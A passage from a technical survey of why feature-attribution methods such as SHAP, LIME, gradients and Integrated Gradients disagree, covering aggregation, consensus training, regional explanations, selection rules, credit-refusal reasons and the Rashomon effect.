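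Agreement also supports only the claim that the methods share. The gradient and LIME may both indicate that a word matters without showing what would happen if a different word replaced it. For the two functions at the start of this section, the gradient and Integrated Gradients both give a score of 1 on f, but on g the gradient gives −1 and Integrated Gradients gives 1. This disagreement shows that g must turn downwards somewhere between the baseline and the input. Agreement would be some evidence that the function is fairly straight between those points, but not proof, since a function can rise and fall several times in between and still get a score of 1 from both methods.

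## Ways to reduce or live with disagreement

### Averaging the attributions

Averaging makes sense when several attributions are noisy estimates of the same quantity. For example, the average of ten KernelSHAP runs with different random masks is usually closer to the exact Shapley values than a single run. Averaging attributions from different methods is harder to justify because the methods measure different things.

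In the three-feature example, the gradient is (6, 1, 2) and the Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5, 1.8). The gradient gives rates of change and Shapley values give shares of the output, so the two have no natural common scale. The choice of scale determines which feature ranks first in the average:

| Scaling before averaging | x1 | x2 | x3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 1.25 | 1.9 | x1 |
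| Divide by the largest score | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.67 | x1 |
| Stretch each list to run from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | x3 |
| Replace scores by ranks (lower is better) | 1.75 | 2.75 | 1.5 | x3 |

Pirie and others proposed averaging the ranks, as in the last row, in 2023 (cited in Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*). Pratama and Tseng used the scaling in the third row to combine SHAP and LIME for their credit model, but then argued against doing so. They say the average of two rankings with different orders "is not the consensus of anything", so they suggest combining the sets of top features instead.

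Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights of the average separately for each prediction. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. One version minimises infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the effect of removing features:

infidelity = average of (sum of the removed features' scores − fall in the output)²

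The average is over random removals. Another version minimises how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly, and a third minimises both. Each version is a quadratic problem that standard software solves quickly.

Decker and colleagues prove that the error of a weighted combination of attribution methods equals the weighted average of the methods' errors minus a term for how much the methods differ. The combination's error is therefore never higher than that average. With the best weights, the combination does at least as well as the best single method, because all the weight can go to that method.

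For example, suppose the test removes two of the three features at a time. Occlusion's scores, (3, 3, 1.8), have an infidelity of 3, and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 1.5. The best mixture is one third occlusion and two thirds Shapley values, which gives (2, 2, 1.8) and an infidelity of 1. If the test instead removes one feature at a time, all the weight goes to occlusion, and if it removes all three at once, all the weight goes to the Shapley values. x3 ranks last in the first two cases and first in the third. Optimising the mixture therefore replaces the choice of method with a choice of which removals to test.

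The experiments used image classifiers. On one of them, ResNet-18, the best single method had an infidelity of 2.92, the plain average 2.93 and the optimised average 2.60. The improvement persisted when the test replaced pixels in a different way from the optimisation. On a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels, two of the seven single methods beat the average optimised for infidelity, and the average optimised for stability did best. Stability alone is a poor goal, though, because an explainer that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable.

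The user also has to run every method, and optimising for stability requires explaining 50 altered copies of each input. Decker and colleagues converted all scores to absolute values, which removes their signs, so a lender who needs to know which features counted against an applicant could not tell from these scores.

### Training the classifier for agreement

Another approach changes the classifier instead of the attributions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* adds a reward for agreement between two explainers to the usual training loss:

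loss = (1 − λ)·prediction loss − λ·[ μ·Spearman + (1 − μ)·Pearson ]

Here λ sets the importance of agreement relative to accuracy, and μ sets the balance between the two correlations. The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement. Training needs explainers whose outputs can be differentiated, so the experiments used the gradient and Integrated Gradients, with a smooth approximation of the ranks.

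The researchers trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California housing data, with λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96% on test data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the loss, rose from 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. On a dataset about electricity prices, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

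The classifier might achieve agreement by making every explanation uninformative, so the researchers tested for this by adding columns of random numbers to the data. On the electricity data, LIME put a random column in its top five for 11.8% of predictions after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. This is evidence against uninformative explanations, but it doesn't show that the explainers rank the useful columns correctly.

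Consensus training also made the networks closer to linear. Linearity alone does not explain the increase in agreement, because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made the networks similarly linear but barely increased agreement. Linearity may have helped so little because the gradient and SHAP can rank features differently even for an exactly linear model.

For text, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, tried two penalties that don't involve explainers at all. Both address the mixing of words inside the network, which can make the internal vectors for different words nearly alike. The penalties are

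conicity = average cosine similarity between each word's vector and the mean vector

tying = average squared distance between each word's vector and that word's embedding

Minimising conicity spreads the vectors apart, and minimising tying keeps each one close to its own word. Mohankumar and colleagues introduced the conicity penalty and Tutek and Šnajder introduced the tying penalty, both in 2020, to make attention weights more faithful.

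Jukić and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and a SHAP variant of each. The table shows the average agreement over all pairs of methods, before and after adding the tying penalty. F1 measures classification performance by combining precision and recall. SUBJ separates subjective from objective sentences, and TREC separates questions about people from questions about things.

| Classifier | Dataset | Kendall | Pearson | F1 |
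|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | SUBJ | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.89 |
| BiLSTM | SST-2 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.65 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.78 |
| BiLSTM | TREC | 0.37 → 0.68 | 0.52 → 0.93 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| BiLSTM | IMDB | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.86 |
| DistilBERT | SUBJ | 0.18 → 0.36 | 0.31 → 0.57 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 0.15 → 0.33 | 0.28 → 0.60 | 0.83 → 0.82 |
| DistilBERT | TREC | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.35 → 0.53 | 0.92 → 0.91 |
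| DistilBERT | IMDB | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.51 | 0.86 → 0.88 |

Tying raised agreement in every case and lowered F1 by at most three points. The size of that drop is a little uncertain, because the agreement figures come from the last round of training and the F1 figures from the best round. Conicity was less reliable. It lowered the Pearson correlation for the BiLSTM on IMDB from 0.72 to 0.64 and had no effect for DistilBERT on SST-2 or TREC. The BiLSTM averages are also higher than they should be, because DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant gave identical scores on that network.

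Jukić and colleagues argue that Pearson's correlation is the better measure for text because it hardly reacts to the order of unimportant words. They take its higher values as a sign that rank correlation understates agreement. But the two measures have different scales. For normally distributed scores,

Kendall = (2/π)·arcsin(Pearson)

so a Pearson correlation of 0.28 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.18. DistilBERT's Kendall correlation on SST-2 was 0.15. Attribution scores aren't normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most of the gap on DistilBERT comes from the scales and not from unimportant words.

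The methods agreed less on easy texts than on ambiguous ones, so a confident prediction doesn't mean that the methods will agree. On SST-2 without a penalty, the average Pearson correlation was 0.24 for texts that the model classified correctly in all five rounds of training, and 0.36 for those it got right in two or three. Jukić and colleagues suspect that easy texts contain so much evidence that small changes barely affect the prediction, which leaves gradient-based methods little to measure.

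It is unclear whether training for agreement makes attributions more faithful. The consensus loss falls when two explainers match each other, even if neither matches the classifier. Training for agreement also makes that agreement much weaker as independent evidence of faithfulness. The resulting classifier may be easier to explain, but it differs from the one that would have been trained without the consensus loss. For example, if the three-feature function lost its interaction, most methods would agree, but the predictions would be wrong wherever the interaction was real.

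The case for tying is somewhat stronger, because tying acts on a plausible cause of unfaithful attributions and never uses the attributions themselves. But Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that treating agreement as evidence assumes most methods are close to the truth, an assumption they can't verify. Their four methods are also closely related. A more direct test would be to plant shortcut tokens in the training data, train the classifier with and without tying, and compare how often each method finds them.

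### Splitting the data into regions

A classifier with strong interactions overall may have almost none within parts of the data. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the example 3·x1·x2, where x1 averages 0 and x2 is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. For the record (2, 1), the output is 6. Learning x1 alone leaves the expected output at 0, because the two values of x2 cancel out. Learning x1 when x2 is already known raises the expected output by 6, and the Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 3. If the comparison includes only records where x2 is 1, the function becomes 3·x1, and all three calculations give x1 a value of 6.

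Laberge and colleagues use a decision tree called an FD-Tree to find regions where the classifier is close to additive. At each step, the algorithm tries splits on different features and thresholds and keeps the one that leaves the classifier closest to additive on both sides. To explain a record, the explainers then use only records from its region as the baseline. Building the tree requires the classifier's output for every pair of records with features swapped between them, so the experiments used samples of 600 records. On six real datasets, the regions could increase agreement between explanations of random forests and boosted trees.

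Computing scores within regions of the data can also remove misleading ones. In a test function similar to one by Laberge and colleagues, the output equals column a when column s is positive and column b otherwise, and all three columns range evenly from −1 to 1. For a record with a = 0.4, b = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the output is 0.4. The Shapley values over the whole dataset are 0.3 for a, 0.2 for b and −0.1 for s, although changing b would not change this record's output. When the values are computed only over records with positive s, a gets the full 0.4 and b gets 0. *Regional Explanations* (2025) likewise finds that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably detect locally important features, even with exact computation and independent features.

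But the scores the methods agree on depend on the region. In the three-feature example, fixing x2 at 3 turns x1²·x2 into 3·x1². With a baseline of (0, 3, 0), occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give (3, 0, 1.8). If x1 is fixed at 1 instead, with a baseline of (1, 0, 0), they all give (0, 3, 1.8), so the top feature changes from x1 to x2. The feature that defines the region gets a score of zero, so the explanation is incomplete without the rule for the region.

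Real regions usually cover a range of values, so some interaction remains. With a baseline of (0, 2.5, 0), occlusion gives x1 an attribution of 3, the Shapley value gives 2.75 and Integrated Gradients gives 2.83. These are much closer together than the original 3, 1.5 and 2.

GRANITE extends the approach to correlated features by searching for regions where marginal and conditional values match. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on models that predict hourly bike rentals. For boosted trees, a single split left 30% of the disagreement caused by interactions, and three levels of splits left 4%. For the disagreement between marginal and conditional values, the figures were 36% and 11%. These experiments compared curves of a feature's effect with and without its interactions, so they don't measure how far SHAP and LIME would converge on a classifier.

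Regions work best when a feature's effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends. If the effect changes smoothly, the tree needs a long list of regions, which is hard to read. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a split can also get quite different explanations, because their baselines differ.

Grouping features removes interactions without splitting the data. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad prove that interactions between groups cause the disagreement that arises once features are grouped. Without such interactions, a single explanation is optimal by all the faithfulness measures they consider. In the three-feature example, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give 3 to the group of x1 and x2 and 1.8 to x3. However, the grouped attributions don't show how x1 compares with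 x2, and if every feature were in one group, the methods would agree perfectly but would not explain the prediction.

### Reporting what the methods share

A more cautious option is to report only the comparisons between features that all the attributions support. This gives a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unranked. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both put x3 ahead of x2, and neither puts x2 ahead of x1, but they disagree about x1 and x3. The report would place x2 no higher than the other two and leave x1 and x3 unranked relative to each other. Adding occlusion, which ranks x3 last, would leave x2 and x3 unranked too. Laberge and others used partial orders in 2023 for a related problem, in which several equally accurate models give different explanations.

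Adding a method to a partial order can only remove statements, so one bad method can remove many of them. A random ranking would remove about half. The number of statements that survive should also be compared with the number expected by chance, because two random rankings agree on the order of half of all pairs, and four agree on an eighth. On DistilBERT without a penalty, two methods typically order fewer than 60% of word pairs the same way, so a partial order would consist largely of chance agreements.

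Laberge and colleagues describe a simpler version by Roy and others (2022), which reports only the features that appear in both top-k lists with the same sign. This suits a lender who needs a few defensible reasons rather than a full ranking. This filter would have kept at most eight of the top ten features in Pratama and Tseng's comparison. Laberge and colleagues object that such filtering, like averaging ranks, does not explain why the methods disagree.

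The alternative is to show users where explanations conflict. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues asked three specialists to evaluate XALIGN, their interface for comparing explanations side by side. The specialists found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one without a background in explanation methods had more trouble relating the rules to the attributions. An evaluation by three people can't show that the interface improves decisions. In the last step of the workflow, users resolve contradictions with their own subject knowledge and may change the explainer. This could be risky, because an explainer that matches their expectations may hide the classifier's mistakes.

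Reporting standards are the cheapest response. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, based on five choices that such studies often leave unstated:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference input or baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input, for methods that use one
- the distribution of altered inputs
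- the rule by which a propagation method divides scores between layers

Researchers should also state which output they are explaining, since converting the three-feature score into a probability moved x3 from first place to last. Without these details, nobody can check a claim like "x3 is the most important feature." Another researcher could reproduce the result if it were written as "x3 has the largest Shapley value for the raw score, with absent features set to zero." Readers can also tell from this wording that the ranking may not hold for another baseline and doesn't describe the effect of a small change in x3.

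## Rules that select by attribution

A selection rule uses an explainer to score candidates, such as columns of a table or reasons for refusing a loan, and keeps the k with the highest scores. When two attributions conflict, a reader can consider both, but a selection rule has to use one of them.

### When a new explainer changes the selection

If two explainers have a feature agreement of a, meaning they share a fraction a of their top k features, replacing one with the other changes a fraction 1 − a of the selection. In the three-feature example with k = 2, Integrated Gradients keeps x1 and x3 while occlusion keeps x1 and x2, so a is 0.5 and half the selection changes. With k = 1, Integrated Gradients keeps x1 and Shapley values keep x3, so the whole selection changes. On the news items described earlier, the gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61 on the top 11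 words, so switching between them would replace about four of the 11.

This calculation requires running both explainers. A user who has run only one can still check the selection, given a limit on how far the other's scores could differ. Suppose the two explainers give candidate i the scores si and ti on the same scale, and no candidate's two scores differ by more than e. The gap at the cut is the lowest score among the kept candidates minus the highest among the rejected ones. If the gap under s exceeds 2e, both explainers select the same candidates. To prove it, take any kept candidate i and any rejected candidate j. Then si − sj > 2e, and so

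ti ≥ si − e > sj + e ≥ tj

which means that i still ranks above j.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give scores of (1.5, 1.5, 1.8) and (2, 1, 1.8), so e is 0.5 and the gap must exceed 1 to guarantee the same selection. With k = 1, the gap under Shapley values is only 0.3, and the selection changes from x3 under Shapley values to x1 under Integrated Gradients. If x3 were 1.3 instead of 0.9, its score would be 2.6 under both methods. The gap under Shapley values would then be 1.1, and both methods would select x3.

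The condition is sufficient but not necessary. LIME with a width of 1.5 gives (1.67, 1.67, 1.8), which differs from the Shapley values by at most 0.17. The Shapley gap of 0.3 is just under 2e, yet both methods keep x3. The condition also needs a common scale, so it can't be used to compare the gradient with Shapley values. It works for a single method's sampling noise or a trained explainer's error, if either can be bounded.

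### Dropping columns with small SHAP scores

A common way to simplify a model is to average the absolute SHAP scores of each column over many records and drop the columns with the lowest averages. Averaging makes this rule more stable than selecting features for a single record, because differences between explainers can partly cancel. But the rule can be stable and still drop the wrong columns. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a column with an average of zero is not safe to drop.

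The counterexample from Bhattacharjee and colleagues has two columns, and all the real records lie on a ring in the plane. The function depends on the first column, yet that column's marginal SHAP score is zero everywhere on the ring. Marginal scores also depend on the function's outputs off the ring, and the counterexample uses outputs chosen to make the first column's score zero.

The same thing can happen with only four records. Suppose (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are equally common, and the model is

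f(x1, x2) = x1·(1 − 4·x2²)

On all four records f equals x1, so x1 is the only column anyone needs. Now take the record (1, 0):

| Known columns | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x1 | −1 |
| x2 | 0 |
| both | 1 |

The −1 comes from combining x1 = 1 with the x2 values of other records. Half of those values are 0, which gives an output of 1, and half are 1 or −1, which gives −3. Adding x1 first therefore lowers the expected output by 1, and adding it second raises it by 1, so the SHAP score is 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. On (−1, 0) the signs reverse, and on the other two records both scores are 0. The mean absolute scores are 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, so the rule drops x1 and keeps a column that can't distinguish an output of 1 from an output of −1.

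Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose fixing this by shuffling each column of the table separately before computing the scores. The shuffled table contains combinations such as (1, 1), where the scores do not cancel. In the four-record example, both columns then average 0.5, and x1 no longer looks useless.

If the score for column i is zero on every combination the shuffling can produce, the function f provably doesn't depend on that column. The proof writes the score as A − B, where A averages the expected outputs over sets of known columns that include column i, and B averages them over sets that don't. If the score is always zero, A equals B, and since B can't depend on column i, neither can A. The hard part is using Lie algebra to show that A depends on column i whenever f does.

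For scores that are small but not zero, they give a bound. If f lies between 0 and 1, there are d columns, and column i has an average absolute score of at most ε on the shuffled data, then some function g that ignores column i satisfies

average of (f − g)² over the shuffled data < d²·ε

The bound is loose. With 20 columns and an average score of 0.0005, it allows a squared error of 0.2, while always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25. To guarantee a typical error of 0.1, the average score would have to be at most 0.000025. The error is also averaged over shuffled records, many of which may be impossible, so the error on real records could be larger. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, whether or not its estimates are close to the exact Shapley values.

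The repair also misses some columns that could be dropped. In the four-record example, x2 keeps its average of 0.5, although f equals x1 on all the real records. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say there are better ways to eliminate features. Retraining without the column and comparing accuracy on held-out data tests the decision more directly.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

The American rule on credit refusals leaves the choice of method largely to the lender. The CFPB commentary accepts the two ways of comparing an applicant's points with an average described in the first section, and any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either. The lender must draw its reasons from the factors the system actually scored, and may not leave out a principal reason even if the applicant would not understand its connection with creditworthiness.

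For a scorecard that adds up points, marginal Shapley values meet this standard exactly. Each feature's value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average points for it in the background records, so using all applicants as the background reproduces one of the accepted methods, and using those near the passing mark reproduces the other. This exact match doesn't hold for models with interactions, and the commentary doesn't define "substantially similar".

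In a 2022 circular, the CFPB reminded lenders to validate explanation methods that only approximate a model. A second circular, CFPB (2023), addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on a checklist of sample reasons that didn't accurately identify why they had refused somebody. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the underlying duty to give reasons remains. An amended version of the regulation took effect on 21 July 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs, not the notice of reasons.

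The best evidence on how well explainers do this job comes from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, worked with it to test commercial and open-source tools on models trained on American credit-bureau data. Each tool named four features for each of 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10%, the cutoff for refusal. As nobody knew the true reasons, Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests:

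- The neighbour test finds other applicants with nearly the same values on the four features and counts how many of them the model would accept. A low share is good, because it suggests that the four features are enough to explain the refusal.
- The perturbation test changes the four features in the applicant's favour and counts how many refusals become acceptances. Here a high share is good.

The table gives the average results for four tools that ranked features by signed SHAP scores, for three that used LIME, and for random feature selection. The complex models had hundreds of features.

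| Ranking | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Refusals overturned, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Refusals overturned, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, signed SHAP was clearly better on both tests, and LIME was hardly better than chance. On the logistic regression, a different method did better on each test.

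Two other tools ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP scores. On the complex models, 15% to 24% of their neighbours were acceptable applicants, compared with at most 6% for any tool that used signed scores. The loan example from the first section shows why. Debt scored +0.11, income −0.04 and years at the address +0.02, so ranking by size puts income second, although it lowered the predicted risk and so can't be a reason for refusal. Two of the three LIME tools also ranked by absolute size, which may explain part of the difference between LIME and SHAP, but not all of it, since even the best LIME tool had 20% acceptable neighbours.

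A feature that the model never uses can pass the neighbour test if it is closely correlated with one that the model does use, because the neighbours will tend to share both. Passing this test alone therefore doesn't show that the lender has named factors its system scored, which matters for compliance. The perturbation test is stricter on this point. On the complex models, changing the features named by signed SHAP reduced the predicted risk more than changing their closest correlates did.

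Blattner and Spiess also compared the tools' lists with each other. Tools that did well on the tests tended to name the same features, and most of their remaining differences disappeared when related features counted as one. For example, if one tool named mortgage payments 30 days late and another named payments 60 days late, both would count as "mortgage delinquency". Lenders commonly group features this way when they write the notice, which should make the stated reasons more stable than the features behind them. Blattner and Spiess couldn't test the wording of the reasons because the data provider had hidden some feature names.

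A lender could also use the gap condition here, because a small change of method could swap the fourth and fifth reasons if their scores are nearly equal. Adding the fifth is then the safer choice, since the commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason but doesn't forbid listing five. An applicant can't learn from either list how to get approved. Even with the best tool, changing all four features overturned only 15% of refusals by the complex models.

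### Keeping only the highlighted words

For text, a rule can keep only the highest-scoring words. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) uses such a rule in a method called FRESH. It first trains a classifier on full texts and scores each word with an explainer, such as attention or the gradient. It then keeps a fixed share of the words and trains a second classifier on those alone to make the final prediction.

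The second classifier sees only the kept words, however poor the explainer is. This is an advantage over an ordinary attribution, which may highlight words the classifier didn't use. However, the kept words don't explain why the first classifier made its prediction, or show which of them the second classifier relies on. FRESH trains the selector and the classifier separately, so training doesn't reward them for developing a shared code, and it was more accurate than methods that trained the two together. But the explainer still scores words using a model that takes the whole text as input, so the choice of words can still reveal the label, as described in the section on trained explainers.

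Accuracy isn't a good way to choose between explainers for this purpose. A long review usually contains several words that are each enough to reveal its label, so two explainers can keep quite different words and still lead to equally accurate classifiers. A reader who sees only the kept words would then get a different account of the review from each explainer.

The share of words kept affects how stable the selection is. In the invented review from the section on measuring agreement, the highest scores were 0.40 for "superb", 0.30 for "long", 0.25 for "truly", 0.12 for "too" and 0.10 for "film". Keeping three words leaves a gap of 0.13 between the last word kept and the first one dropped, so the selection stays the same if every score is off by less than 0.065. Keeping four leaves a gap of only 0.02, so every score must be off by less than 0.01. A rule that keeps the same percentage of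 every text will often place the cutoff between words with nearly equal scores.

### Choosing examples for a reviewer

Somebody checking a classifier can read only a few explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues' SP-LIME, which they introduced together with LIME, chooses which ones to show. It explains a large set of examples and calculates the overall importance of each feature j from the absolute coefficients Wij in example i:

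Ij = √( Σi Wij )

SP-LIME then looks for the set of examples whose explanations cover the most important features, measured by the sum of Ij over every feature with a nonzero coefficient in at least one explanation. Finding the best set is too slow, so it adds one example at a time, choosing the one that increases the sum most. This is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest possible sum.

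Suppose the explanations of three newsgroup posts contain these coefficients:

| Post | "Posting" | "Host" | "God" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The importances are 1.05, 0.84 and 0.63. A rule that kept the two posts with the largest total scores would show posts 1 and 2, which both reveal the same problem. SP-LIME picks one of them and then post 3, because the other would add nothing.

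A post's value therefore depends on which posts SP-LIME has already chosen, so the gap condition applies only to one step at a time. The rule can also fail with a different explainer. SP-LIME counts a word as covered if its coefficient is nonzero, which makes sense for LIME because it sets all but a few coefficients to zero. Integrated Gradients gives nearly every word a nonzero score, so each post would cover nearly all its words and SP-LIME would favour long posts. One would have to set small scores to zero first, and the choice of threshold would affect which posts SP-LIME selects.

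### Choosing between classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could use these explanations to choose the better of two classifiers. Both classifiers did the same task as the newsgroup classifier in the first section. One was trained on the original newsgroup data, and the other on a version from which the researchers had removed many misleading words. On held-out newsgroup posts, the original classifier was right 94.0% of the time and the cleaned one 88.6%. On a new set of web pages about the same two subjects, the original was right 57.3% of the time and the cleaned one 69.0%, so anyone who chose by the usual test accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

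For each combination of explainer and way of choosing examples, 100 people recruited online, none of them machine-learning experts, chose which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The table shows how many chose correctly. The alternative explainer greedily removed the most influential words until the prediction changed.

| Explainer | Random examples | Examples chosen for coverage |
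|---|---|---|
| Greedy removal | 68% | 80% |
| LIME | 75% | 89% |

Choosing the examples well helped slightly more than choosing the better explainer, though both helped. In a further experiment, 27 graduate students examined an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Before they saw explanations, 10 trusted it, and afterwards only 3 did. No control group took a second look without explanations, but the number of students who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, which suggests that the explanations caused the drop in trust.

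These are favourable cases because the faults were easy to recognise, unlike the hidden signals in Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

A rule can also compare classifiers without a person, by preferring the one that an explainer fits best. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, build this preference into training:

loss = prediction error + γ · error of the best linear model around each input

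A larger γ favours classifiers that are nearly linear in small neighbourhoods. Explanations of the resulting classifiers had higher fidelity, and participants in a user study found them more useful. This aim is sensible for somebody who plans to rely on local linear explanations, but a good fit doesn't show that the classifier has learned the right thing. The classifier that relied on "Posting" could be perfectly linear. For the three-feature function, LIME's R² was 0.80 at a width of 1.5, whereas a competing additive function would get 1, so the rule would favour the additive function even if the interaction were real.

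Which classifier fits best also depends on the surrogate. Suppose one feature, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Classifier A returns x, and classifier B returns 0 up to x = 0.5 and 1 above that.

| Surrogate | R² for A | R² for B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.75 |
| Tree with one split | 0.75 | 1 |

A rule based on linear surrogates selects classifier A, and one based on small trees selects classifier B, but neither result depends on which classifier is more accurate.

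### Attributions of equally accurate classifiers

A lender or scientist can often choose among many about equally accurate classifiers, and the choice can change the attributions even if the explainer stays the same. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured this by training 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 BiLSTMs on the AG News texts. Within each dataset, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers kept the networks within 5% of the best accuracy and compared attributions only where two networks predicted the same class.

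The networks' output probabilities were nearly indistinguishable, but their top features often differed a lot. The straight-line distance between their attributions was small, though, for gradient methods on the simpler tables. For KernelSHAP on news, some of the difference is noise from the explainer itself. With 300 samples, two runs on the same network were on average 0.95 apart, which is large when the output is a probability, compared with 0.012 for LIME.

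Müller and colleagues also ranked pairs of explainers by how much they agreed, separately for each network. When they measured agreement by the top features, the average Kendall correlation between two networks' rankings ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the dataset and on whether signs counted. These averages are too high because they include only statistically significant correlations. An agreement a measured on one network may therefore be a poor guide to how much of the selection would change on another, even one with the same design.

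*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* goes further, concluding that models with "identical predictive behavior" can have very different attributions and that the type of model drives the difference. It used 24 datasets and compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of five models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and logistic regression) on test cases where all five predicted the same label. Spearman's correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression.

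However, the models did not behave identically. They gave the same label on the chosen cases, but SHAP explains a score, and two classifiers can reach the same label with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. SHAP values also depend on the model's outputs for many other inputs, and on average at least one of the five models gave a different label for 32% of the test data. Suppose the label is positive when the score is above 2.5. At (1, 3, 0.9), the three-feature function gives 4.8 and the function 5·x3 gives 4.5, so both labels are positive. Their Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5, 1.8) and (0, 0, 4.5), and both are correct. Two models that compute the same function have equal marginal Shapley values, given the same background data.

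Nor were the models equally accurate. Logistic regression averaged 79.2%, and the tree models averaged 81.8% to 82.7%.

The paper also used different explainers for the two types of model, TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. These can differ in their value function and in whether they explain a probability or a raw score. In a check on only five datasets that used LIME for every model, the difference between the two averages shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The paper attributes this to LIME's linear surrogate. That may be part of the reason, but the check doesn't show how much of the original difference came from the explainers.

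The paper presents another experiment as its central result. It trained XGBoost twice on the same data with different random seeds, and the correlation between the two sets of attributions was 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.000. Between XGBoost and logistic regression it was 0.369. The paper infers that random variation in training explains none of the difference between the two model types. But the main study used XGBoost's default settings, which build each tree from all the rows and columns, so changing the seed does not change the model. If this experiment used the same settings, it compared two identical models. Müller and colleagues' networks show what can happen when the seed does change the model.

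A later comparison in the same paper includes neural networks and supports this doubt:

| Pair of models | Average correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks disagree almost as much as two models of different types. The paper acknowledges that this complicates its account and explains the disagreement as random variation in training.

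It also offers a proof that the difference between trees and linear models persists with unlimited data if the true relation contains an interaction, and disappears if the relation is additive. The second claim is wrong. If the outcome depends on x1² + x2 and x1 is spread evenly around zero, the relation is additive, but a linear model gives x1 no weight while a tree model gives it credit. When there is an interaction, a tree model with unlimited data learns it and a linear model can't, so the two become different functions and should have different attributions.

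The comparisons among the tree models are more convincing, because those models were similar in accuracy and the paper explained them all with TreeSHAP. Their average correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, so choosing between two good tree models can change which features rank highest.

How much this matters depends on what the selection is for. A scientist who drops columns to learn which ones matter in nature should want the same result from several good models. The paper proposes a reliability score for this, the average correlation between the attributions of all the available models for one case. When the score for four models was above 0.7, the fifth model agreed with them in 89% of cases, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same data as these figures, so they may work less well on other data. A lender's notice, however, must give the factors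 that the lender's own system scored, so its reasons can be right even if another model would have refused the same applicant for other reasons.
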